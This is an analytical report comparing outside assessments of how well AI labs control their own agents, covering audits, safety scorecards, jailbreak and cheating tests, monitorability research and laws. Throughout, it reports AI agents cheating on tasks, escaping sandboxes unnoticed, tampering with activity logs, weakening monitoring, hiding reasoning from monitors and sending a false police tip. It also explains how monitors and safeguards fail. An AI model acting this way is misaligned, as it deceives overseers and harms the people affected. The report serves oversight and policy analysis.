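Other outside reviewers have ties to the labs. METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its work, but KSL reports that AI companies have given METR access to their models and credits for using them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) says that the auditing institute AVERI took no compensation for its audit work with Google DeepMind and refuses cash from leading AI companies and their executives. However, AVERI accepts credits for using models from six companies, including Google DeepMind. Guidelight needs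 less of this help because anyone can read public documents for free.

### What a full audit would add

Miles Brundage of AVERI is also the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026). The paper argues that transparency alone can't justify trust in the leading labs, because many of the relevant details are rightly confidential and take expertise to interpret. It sets out a detailed proposal for outside auditors to verify the companies' claims using deep, secure access to private information. Adler is one of the paper's many authors, who did not necessarily endorse all of it.

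The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit can provide.

| Level | What it involves | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly assess particular systems | The best of current practice, and the recommended starting point for frontier AI in general |
| 2 | Auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's statements and take a broader view of risks across the company | Recommended as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies |
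| 3 | Auditors take fewer assumptions for granted and examine more of the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Auditors can also rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

METR's Frontier Risk Report seems to fall between levels 1 and 2. It looked at whole companies and used a lot of private information, but it accepted some of the companies' statements and allowed companies to leave without explanation.

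A level 2 audit could settle many of the questions that Guidelight had to leave open. Auditors could find out whether Meta has a containment plan by asking to see it. They could interview the staff on call for emergencies, watch a drill, and compare the company's list of where a model runs with where it is actually running. They could also measure a monitor's catch rate by staging misbehaviour of their own choosing, which would be a harder test than cases picked by the monitor's developers.

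The auditors could then publish their conclusions without publishing the plan. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full version to the company's board, and in some cases a regulator, and a summary to the public. This would address most of the security and competition concerns. It might also ease the legal concern, because the auditors would describe what they found on a particular date, whereas a company that publishes a policy makes a promise about the future.

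Even a good audit would soon be out of date. Anthropic announced new monitoring 13 days after Guidelight's cut-off for evidence. Brundage and colleagues recommend keeping audits current with fresh reviews after serious incidents and continuous automated checks for changes in how systems are set up. A daily test that sent a sample request through every route to Claude and checked whether the filters blocked it would probably have found the contractor problem within about a day.

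Brundage has suggested funding audits through an industry-wide fund, or a rule that companies can pay for an audit but can't choose the auditor, according to MINT Research. The paper also calls for a body to oversee auditors that could revoke their accreditation. Without these protections, labs could shop around for the most lenient auditor.

A level 2 audit would still not catch every company that set out to deceive its auditors. Only level 4 is meant to catch them all, and the paper proposes research and early trials to find out how to make it work.

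## Do other assessments reach the same result?

Until auditors can check the labs this thoroughly, the best available test of Guidelight's grades is to compare them with other outsiders' findings. Four other assessments are useful for this, but they measure quite different things, so a company can deserve a good result on one and a bad result on another.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, published about twice a year, covers nearly everything a lab does about safety. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Lily Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI, scores only what companies promise in their published safety policies.

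The research nonprofit FAR.AI and the startup Gray Swan test AI models instead of reading documents. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks four models by how hard it is for a user to get dangerous help from them. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, includes similar tests and also measures how agents behave while they work.

| Assessment | What it measures | Evidence | Does it cover a lab's control of its own models? |
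|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelight | Controls on AI systems that labs run internally | Public documents | Yes, entirely |
| Future of Life Institute | Safety practices of all kinds | Public documents and a company survey | Directly in 1 of 37 indicators |
| SaferAI | Written safety commitments | 12 published policies | In part |
| FAR.AI | Safeguards against misuse by users | Tests of four models | No |
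| Gray Swan | Misuse safeguards and the behaviour of agents | 17 sets of tests | Only how agents behave, not how labs stop them |

### The AI Safety Index

For the July 2026 edition, seven reviewers graded nine companies in six areas. The evidence cutoff was 3 June, before the summer's break-ins came to light. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66), followed by OpenAI with a C (2.28) and Google DeepMind with a C (2.01). Meta got a D+ (1.32) and xAI an F (0.65).

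One indicator, which is very close to Guidelight's subject, covers whether a company has technical controls to detect and prevent misaligned behaviour during internal use. It is one of four in the area of existential safety, which concerns preparation for AI that could match or exceed human abilities. If the reviewers weighted the four equally, it would make up about 4% of a company's overall grade. Much of the rest depends on matters such as whistleblower protection, watermarks and military work, so the overall grade is a poor guide to whether a lab can stop its own agents.

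The grades for existential safety are more relevant. Anthropic and OpenAI both got a D+, the highest grade any company received. Google DeepMind got a D, and Meta and xAI got an F. This order is nearly the same as Guidelight's.

Anthropic's overall lead over OpenAI comes mostly from governance, information sharing and the area covering harm from current models, so the index doesn't really contradict Guidelight's tie. But the agreement is weaker than it looks, because the existential safety grade is based partly on publishing research and supporting outside researchers, which won't stop an agent misbehaving today.

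Some reviewers' comments come closer to Guidelight's conclusion. One reviewer argued that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is inadequate as a lab's main safety strategy because "detection is not prevention". The institute also advised Anthropic to take prevention as seriously as detection. This supports Guidelight's general worry, although Guidelight gave Anthropic equal scores for the two.

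The reviewers also raised problems that better monitoring software would not fix, including who has the authority to stop a model. At Google DeepMind, it was unclear which internal body could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. At OpenAI, leaders could override the group that advises them on safety. OpenAI also disclosed that its staff were already using the model widely before outside testers had finished looking for dangers.

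### Have the labs' grades changed?

The Future of Life Institute has published three editions of its index since the middle of 2025. The first of these had six reviewers and covered seven companies, and the December edition had eight of each.

| | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 (C+) | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 2.10 (C) | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
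| Google DeepMind | 1.76 (C−) | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) |
| xAI | 1.23 (D) | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) |
| Meta | 1.06 (D) | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
| Indicators | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| Reviewers | 6 | 8 | 7 |

These editions are only roughly comparable. Just four people served on all three panels, and not every reviewer graded every area. The institute also changed the tests behind the grades for current harms. In December it dropped two measures of how well models resist attacks, and in July 2026 it added indicators for serious incidents and military use. The last two editions are easier to compare, since 35 of the 37 indicators carried over.

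Changes of a few hundredths are therefore not meaningful. Anthropic's score has barely moved in a year. OpenAI went from a C+ to a C because its score fell by 0.03, to just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. One sentence in the July 2026 edition still gives OpenAI a C+, but the C in the grade table fits the institute's usual practice of rounding down.

Larger changes in a company's results can reflect how much it discloses as much as how safe it is. When Google DeepMind's score rose by 0.32 in late 2025, the institute credited the company with completing its survey and sharing details of its whistleblowing policy. Meta skipped the survey for December 2025 but completed it for July 2026, and rose from sixth place to fourth. xAI did the reverse and fell from fourth to seventh. Its grades dropped most in governance and information sharing, where saying nothing lowers a grade especially sharply.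 Meta had also published a more detailed safety policy, so the survey is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Mistral, the French company that came last with 0.33, told Axios that the index penalises companies with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*). Mistral's customers decide how to adapt these models and can add the safety controls they need.

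This is a reasonable objection to some of the indicators, such as whether a developer prevents others from removing a model's safeguards by retraining it. But it doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published a safety policy, which SaferAI notes it promised to do at a summit in Seoul in 2024. A company that releases its models' weights also still needs to control the agents it uses internally. The objection doesn't affect Guidelight's results, because Guidelight didn't grade Mistral.

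Axios also points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risks, and that several reviewers share its concerns. Less worried reviewers might have given every company higher grades. The panel's views less obviously explain why Anthropic ranked above xAI.

### What the companies promise in writing

SaferAI scored 12 companies' safety policies against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. OpenAI got 33%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%.

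The low scores partly reflect the standard SaferAI chose. Nuclear operators have had decades to develop their practices, and SaferAI describes its criteria as aspirational. But a company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%, so the labs could score much higher without inventing anything.

The SaferAI finding most relevant to Guidelight's assessment is that the companies' measures against loss of control were vastly underdeveloped, and that most policies described research directions instead of specific safeguards. Guidelight found the same weakness a year later when it looked for containment plans.

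A score for promises doesn't show whether a company keeps them. SaferAI gives the example of xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without a model card (a public account of its abilities and test results) despite committing to share such results. SaferAI also didn't judge the quality of the promised processes, so a policy could earn marks for setting a danger threshold even if the threshold was far too high.

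Anthropic's 34% is also out of date, because SaferAI scored a May 2025 version of the company's policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026.

### Where the rankings agree and differ

The three scorecards use different scales, so the table converts the overall scores to percentages of the maximum.

| | Guidelight | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | SaferAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50% | 62% | 34% |
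| OpenAI | 50% | 53% | 33% |
| Google | 30% | 47% | 20% |
| xAI | 17% | 15% | 16% |
| Meta | 13% | 31% | 21% |

Anthropic and OpenAI lead on all three scorecards. Two random rankings of five companies would have the same top two one time in ten, so this agreement would be only moderate evidence even if the scorecards were independent. They are not fully independent, because all three rely heavily on what companies publish, and the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's criteria and some of its evidence to grade safety policies.

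Meta and xAI swap places because the scorecards measure different things. Guidelight put xAI ahead by one point out of 30 because of xAI's scores for prevention. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team, and criticised it over reports that people had used Grok to make sexualised images of others, including minors. That is a serious failing, but it has little to do with whether xAI can halt an agent on its own systems. In both 2025 editions of its scorecard, the institute had put xAI slightly ahead of Meta.

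SaferAI's results are harder to reconcile with Guidelight's. SaferAI gave xAI 5% for risk treatment, which covers the safeguards a company commits to. This was the lowest score of the 12 companies, while Meta got 20%. Both assessments may be right, because SaferAI's category includes defences against theft and misuse, and Guidelight could consider newer documents. Still, it is unclear which of the two companies has better control of its agents.

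Whether Google ranks above Meta also depends on the scorer. SaferAI put Meta one point ahead because its policy had clearer commitments on modelling risks and monitoring released models, whereas Google's relied more on phrases such as "if deemed necessary". The Future of Life Institute's reviewers applied SaferAI's criteria to later documents and put Google ahead.

### Two tests of the models

FAR.AI's test avoids the problem of relying on documents. In July 2026, FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a reusable way past a model's safeguards. A method counted only if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biological or cyber attacks.

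| Model | Company | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | More than $14,000 (none found) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | More than $14,000 (none found) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | $58 |

The gap between the strongest models and Grok is more than 240-fold, and may be larger because FAR.AI's search had reached $14,000 without success. FAR.AI warns that this result does not mean the two strongest models are secure. It didn't try every kind of attack, and a skilled attacker could do better than its estimates assume. It also didn't test a Meta model, and all four companies have since released newer models.

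Gray Swan's tracker covers many more models. In it, a single attempt to get help with a chemical weapon had a 1.4% chance of success with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% with Google's Gemini 4 Neon. iAfrica reports that safeguards weaken under sustained pressure. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 19% of the time for Astra and 59% for Neon. Real attempts are probably not independent, because a model that refuses a request once is likely to refuse similar ones, but a low rate per attempt is still less reassuring when the attacker can keep trying.

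The tracker's test most relevant to Guidelight's subject measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Across 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

These differences affect how much cheating a lab's monitors would miss. In 1,000 such runs, Astra would cheat about 8 times and Grok 4.7 about 509 times, so a monitor that caught 60% of the cheating would miss about 3 cases from Astra and about 200 from Grok. But a model's good behaviour doesn't show that its maker could stop a badly behaved one. A low rate of cheating on ordinary tasks also may not hold in other settings, as the cheating by OpenAI's agents in July's hacking test suggests.

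Google does well on some of these tests and badly on others. Its Gemini 4 Argon had the best result on prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against it 2.3% of the time, compared with 94.3% for the worst model, from Nvidia. Google's newer models may also cheat less, since Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, far below the rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These results are for individual models, and averaging them into a verdict on Google would be misleading.

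Gray Swan is tied to OpenAI through its co-founder and chief scientist, Zico Kolter, who leads the safety committee of OpenAI's board, which has the final say on releasing new models, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026). An OpenAI model then ranked first for not cheating. iAfrica reports that Gray Swan says it funds its public tests independently and controls the findings. It also developed 12 new sets of tests with Nvidia, and still published Nvidia's poor result. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them, which is sensible but makes the scores harder for others to check.

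### Stopping a user and stopping a model

FAR.AI tested safeguards meant to stop users, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's held against every attack it tried. Stopping a lab's own model is a different task, so these results do not contradict the idea that labs cannot stop risky behaviour by their own models.

A user who wants help with a weapon can usually only send messages. The lab has trained the model to refuse, and filters check both the request and the answer. If the model refuses properly, the attempt fails even when the filters miss it.

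Training a model to refuse harmful requests may not help if it misbehaves as an agent without being asked to, and researchers often use versions without that training. The agent may also have passwords, tools and hours to work. A lab then has to rely on safeguards outside the model, such as restricted access, gates and circuit breakers. FAR.AI did not test these safeguards.

Some technology is useful for both tasks. For example, the filters on Anthropic's public model would also have stopped its own models' attacks if the company had left the filters on during the tests.

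The scorecards therefore support the claim that no lab has published enough to show it can reliably stop its own agents in time. They don't support the broader claim that labs cannot stop risky behaviour. Two labs have shown that they can stop a good deal of misuse, and METR's inside review found that companies could probably shut down a large group of rogue agents if they made it a priority. FAR.AI's results add to the concern about Google and xAI, because at least one model from each was also easy to misuse.

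FAR.AI attributes the strongest safeguards to more than a year of steady investment in several layers of defence. Similar investment would probably improve internal controls too, but progress may be slower because harmful actions by an agent are harder to distinguish from normal ones. A filter for weapons requests only has to detect a fairly narrow set of subjects, whereas an agent can do serious damage with the same commands it uses for legitimate work.

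## Are safety systems falling behind as models improve?

The page title of Nolan's article on the grades describes the labs' safety systems as falling behind, and a subheading makes the same claim about warning systems in particular. The main headline, however, describes the industry as "getting better at spotting dangerous behavior", which is what warning systems are meant to do.

These claims are compatible if warning systems are improving but the models are improving faster. Guidelight's grades can't show whether that is so, because they come from a single assessment in August 2026. The AI Safety Index has earlier editions to compare, but very little of it concerns a lab's control of its own models.

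### What would count as falling behind?

Establishing a trend requires measuring both the models and the safeguards at least twice with the same methods. The results also need a common unit, since a model's coding skill and a monitor's catch rate can't be compared directly. One reasonable unit is the number of real cases of misbehaviour that a lab fails to notice.

The invented lab's monitor caught 60 of 100 real cases a week. A year later in the same example, the lab's agents do ten times as much work.

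| | Real cases a week | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Ten times the activity | 1,000 | 600 | 400 |
| Ten times the activity, but models misbehave a tenth as often | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| The same, but the monitor catches only 40% | 100 | 40 | 60 |

If activity grew and nothing else changed, the monitor would have to catch 96% of cases to keep the number it misses at 40. Better-behaved models would also keep that number at 40, even if the monitor didn't improve. But if those models were also harder to monitor, the number missed would still rise.

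Tenfold growth in a year is plausible. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at list prices, 62% more than in September. Spending may overstate the growth in activity if staff moved to more expensive models, but OpenAI's monitors clearly have much more to review than before.

The table counts every case equally, but a more capable agent can do more damage in a single case. The difficulty of the jobs that agents can carry out therefore matters too.

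### How fast are the models improving?

METR measures this with a "time horizon". *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed the measure and defined it as the time people typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with 50% success. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs models on the same tasks. Models usually succeed less often as the tasks get longer, so METR fits a curve to the results and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon may need only minutes for a task that takes a person two hours, but it will fail at half of such tasks.

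In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. At that rate, models that can handle three-hour tasks today would handle 30-hour tasks in a year. Growth was slower in METR's original data, which covered 2019 to 2025 and gave a doubling time of around seven months, or a little over threefold growth a year (METR, 2026).

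Public models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours in November 2026. Those two points alone imply a doubling every 4.2 months, or sevenfold growth a year. METR changed its tasks between the two measurements, so this estimate doesn't really conflict with the "roughly tenfold" one, but the tenfold figure is only approximate.

Estimates for single models are much rougher. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a range of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. At the current pace, models need more than a year to get from the bottom of that range to the top. The estimates are rough partly because long tasks are expensive to time. For the January version of its test, METR measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

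Real work is also messier than a test. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate how long a research task AI can complete inside a lab. OpenAI's figures support his claim about the level of ability. In October, its agents succeeded at only 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, which is far less than 27 hours.

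It is less clear that growth has been slower. In March the agents succeeded at 23% of those two-to-four-hour tasks, and by October they succeeded at 35% of tasks lasting four to eight hours. If success keeps dropping by about 11 points whenever task length doubles, October's agents would succeed 23% of the time on tasks about four times as long as the March ones. That is nearly the growth METR's rate implies over seven months. Naam measured growth from June to October at an 80% success rate and found it much slower than the forecasts. So the agents may be taking on longer tasks quickly but becoming reliable slowly.

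Agents may also be lagging in the abilities they would need to work against their own lab. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In the spring, METR had found that agents were much weaker at strategy and stealth than at software tasks with checkable results. A tenfold gain on software tasks therefore need not make agents ten times as dangerous.

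### Are models getting harder to monitor?

In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, drew on interviews with 25 experts to set out how oversight of AI systems was likely to weaken. The institute then tracked this in its tests of unreleased models. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". The institute was assessing its own forecast, but a forecast is still more convincing than a pattern noticed afterwards.

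凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, describes an experiment in which models had to solve maths problems without writing down any working. The researchers rated each problem by how long a strong competition student would need to solve it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes, while no earlier model they tested had got beyond about six minutes.

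This weakens but doesn't remove one of METR's main reassurances from the spring, that the most advanced models still had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. Hiding a group of rogue agents from a company would probably take far more than 40 minutes of thought, and a monitor could read whatever planning the model had to write down. A single jump from six minutes to 40 is not enough to project when models could do that planning without writing any of it down.

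A second experiment tested whether models could leave particular content out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but had trouble sustaining it over tens of thousands of words of reasoning. The institute has no figures on how often models leave content out without being told to, which is what a lab would most want to know.

In the third experiment, researchers told models to escape simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the least secure sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without triggering an alert in 45% of its attempts. The rate was below 15% for earlier models and 32% for a newer model that the institute didn't identify.

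However, the 45% leaves out the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try. When those are included, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of runs (45% of the remaining 36%). An older model that never refused could have come close to that overall rate. The experiment shows that the newer model is better at escaping unnoticed when it tries, but not that it would escape unnoticed more often overall. The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

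The labs have reported similar changes in their own models. Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than earlier versions, and OpenAI found the same for GPT-6 Astra. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Mythos 5.2 is much better than previous Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. Companies have little reason to invent bad news about their own products, so their agreement is some evidence that these changes are real.

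OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had tried to tamper with records of their own activity and weaken the monitoring of internal work. But their written reasoning remained transparent in these cases, and METR found no evidence that any agent had successfully tampered with it.

### Why monitoring may keep getting harder

OpenAI researchers studied the causes in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026). They measured how four parts of building a model affect its ability to reason without writing anything down and to control what its written reasoning contains. The four parts are initial training on huge amounts of text, architecture, reinforcement learning, and training on material that other models wrote.

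Unwritten reasoning improved as models got better at predicting text, the basic skill that initial training teaches. Some architectural changes improved it too. Reinforcement learning and training on model-written material could increase a model's control over its written reasoning. Wang and colleagues call the measures of unwritten reasoning and of this control imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

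This supports the claim that safety systems are falling behind more strongly than the institute's scores alone do. Labs can't easily give up better text prediction, because much of a model's general ability comes from it, whereas they could reverse a careless choice in training.

Labs have some choice over the other causes. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic now assesses how a significant algorithmic advance would affect monitorability before using it in training. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) proposes training models to be easier to monitor. The method has to improve the least readable reasoning as well as the average, and leave the model's useful abilities intact. It must also avoid producing a model that writes reassuring text but can still hide things. The researchers admit that no training objective can guarantee this last condition. They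 try to lower the risk by never giving the model feedback from a monitor, so that it doesn't learn to please a particular one.

### Better behaviour, at least in tests

A drop in the share of misbehaviour that monitors catch matters less if models misbehave less often, and the newest models do behave much better in some tests. OpenAI reported that misaligned outcomes on one test of computer use fell from 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.4% for GPT-6 Astra. When Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5 used passwords or files from outside it in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%.

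The first is a more than fivefold fall, and the second is more than twelvefold. If these falls carried over to everyday work, they would offset much or all of a tenfold rise in activity. They also suggest that the labs can correct specific bad habits within months. The improvement isn't universal, though. Gray Swan still caught xAI's Grok 4.7 cheating in about half of its test runs in December.

The main reason for caution is that models increasingly suspect they are being tested. In 96% of runs in one of the UK institute's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Anthropic also found that the model voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models did, and acknowledged that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

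An extreme case shows how much this could matter. If a model suspected a test in 96% of runs and behaved perfectly in all of them, a misbehaviour rate of 3.1% across all runs would mean that it misbehaved in about 78% of the other 4%. The test score alone can't rule out that Mythos 5.2 behaves this way, but that is very unlikely. The two percentages come from different tests, and a model can wonder whether it is in a test without changing what it does.

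A model that suspects it is being tested can also look worse than it is, because it may attack a target more freely if it thinks the target is fake. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic found that its models were too ready to dismiss evidence that their targets were real. So nobody can simply adjust the scores upwards to allow for test awareness.

Redwood Research suggests deciding how far to trust a good test result by measuring how well the model could have faked it. The relevant abilities include noticing that it is being tested, reasoning without writing it down and controlling what its written reasoning contains. The UK institute and the labs have found models improving at several of these. Good behaviour in tests is therefore becoming weaker evidence, even though scores are improving.

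### Monitors that read internal activity

A model can also suspect that it is being tested without saying so. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports cases of this in Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, found using a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary text.

A model represents what it is processing as long lists of numbers. The tool has two parts, which both start as copies of the model under study. One turns a list of numbers into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original. If it is close, the description must have contained much of the information in the numbers.

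But the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable. In principle, the two parts could do well with a description that works as a code between them but misleads a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions nevertheless grew more informative during training, and they checked their findings on Opus 4.6 with other methods. AI investigators with the tool also did better than those without it at working out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model.

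Lindsey, whose interpretability team now concentrates on safety work with nearer-term benefits, says some of the monitors Anthropic runs in production are built on tools of this kind. This is promising because such monitors don't depend on the model writing down its reasoning. But Lindsey's team says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Their reliability is also hard to measure. Staff can stage a forbidden deletion and see whether a monitor flags it, but it is much harder to plant a particular thought in a model and be sure it is there.

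### Which safeguards are falling behind?

The claim that safety systems are falling behind best fits monitors that read models' actions and written reasoning. The UK institute and three labs have found newer models harder to monitor this way, and Wang and colleagues give a plausible reason to expect the trend to continue. But they measured the models, not the monitoring that labs do. A lab can catch more misbehaviour by monitoring more activity, even if its monitor becomes less effective. For example, a lab that monitors half of its agents' activity and catches 60% of the misbehaviour in that half catches 30% overall. If it extends monitoring to everything, it catches 40% overall, even if harder-to-read models have lowered the monitor's catch rate from 60% to 40%. Anthropic widened its monitoring over the summer, so it may be catching more misbehaviour even as each case gets harder to recognise,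 but nobody can tell without catch rates for the same lab at two dates.

Safeguards against misuse by the public do not appear to be falling behind. The UK government reported that the time its testers needed to find a general way past a model's safety rules rose about 40-fold between two generations of models, from minutes to several hours. The testers could still get past every system they tested.

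There is no comparable series for gated actions, circuit breakers or containment plans, the safeguards that Nolan's main headline casts doubt on. OpenAI and Anthropic have added ways to halt an agent since the summer, so their ability to stop one has probably improved from a low starting point, but it is unknown whether it has improved as fast as the agents have.

The labs are putting more work into the problem. OpenAI recorded 77% more working time on safety and alignment in September than in January, and much of the growth came after the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and is moving more than 100 additional staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. At METR's rate, the length of tasks that models can complete grows by about a third in six weeks.

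## What are the labs now obliged or pledged to do?

Labs can easily undo improvements they made voluntarily. OpenAI could shrink its safety work again, and Anthropic could return to its original training schedule. Laws and public pledges might constrain the labs more, depending on whether they cover the six practices Guidelight graded.

In the table below, "required" means a company must have the practice, and "disclosure" means it only has to describe its approach. A dash means that neither applies.

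| Practice | SB 53, California (in force) | AI Kill Switch Act (federal bill) | FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | White House accord (voluntary) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | – | – | – | – |
| Monitor efficacy | – | – | Outside review, in general terms | Pledged, in general terms |
| Gated actions | – | – | – | – |
| Circuit breaking | – | – | – | – |
| Third-party review | Disclosure | – | Required | Pledged, but not publication |
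| Containment plan | Partial disclosure | Ability to shut down a model required | Partial disclosure, with outside review | – |

None of the four mentions gated actions or automatic circuit breakers, the two practices that make up prevention. A lab could score 0 on both and still meet every specific requirement in the table, although a strict outside reviewer under the FRONTIER Act might object.

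### Laws in California, New York and Europe

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. That almost certainly includes all five companies Guidelight graded.

Each company must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage. The framework must describe how the company responds to critical safety incidents and uses outside assessors. It must also cover the risks of using models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

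California had required all this for more than seven months when Guidelight found no containment plan at Meta and gave Anthropic a 0. Neither result means the company broke the law, because a company can describe its incident response in general terms without saying which permissions a misbehaving model would lose.

The state's attorney general can sue a lab that breaks a promise in its framework. But the lab chooses what to promise and can word it vaguely. It can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

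The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just qualifies, and 0.002% for one with revenue of $50 billion. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million while revising the bill. They also narrowed some categories of critical safety incident to include only incidents that actually cause harm.

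Companies must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The Hugging Face break-in would probably count only if OpenAI's agents had deceived the company to subvert its controls. The deception would also have to show a materially increased risk of catastrophe and happen outside a test designed to provoke such deception. OpenAI's test was designed to provoke hacking, not deception of OpenAI, so the break-in arguably, though not clearly, counts.

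The California provision closest to Guidelight's subject requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The public can't request these summaries under the state's public records law, so California's officials may know things about the labs' controls that Guidelight's scorers could not.

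SB 53 also protects employees who work on critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a violation. The protection may be more useful than the fines, since outsiders can rarely tell whether a lab is following its own framework.

New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish and follow frameworks, as in California, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The firm says the final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* gives 1 July 2027, but it predates that version.

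New York's RAISE Act will set a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The maximum fine will be $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the original limits were $10 million and $30 million. Private parties can't sue under the Act, as the risk-management publisher IRMI points out, so a company like Hugging Face would have to seek damages under another law.

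Illinois has gone further on third-party review. Its legislature passed a bill, SB 315, that requires independent audits, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*.

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. In August 2026 the EU gained powers to inspect models due for release there, restrict their sale and fine their makers, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news story on Rep. Ted Lieu's website. The fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover, far more than either American state can impose. The Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, so it is less clear how far it applies to a model that a lab uses only internally. Its duties are also broad, and it largely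 lets companies choose the specific controls.

### Two bills in Congress

The US federal government has mostly relied on voluntary measures. The main exception came in October, after Anthropic revealed that one of its internal agents had tried to fill in visa applications and sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic did not tell the governments involved until months afterwards. The White House then ordered the leading labs to disclose any known incidents of this kind immediately and help the organisations affected. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, calls this the closest the Trump administration had come to mandating anything from the labs. Labs can disclose only the incidents they have noticed, so the order requires the least disclosure from those with the worst detection.

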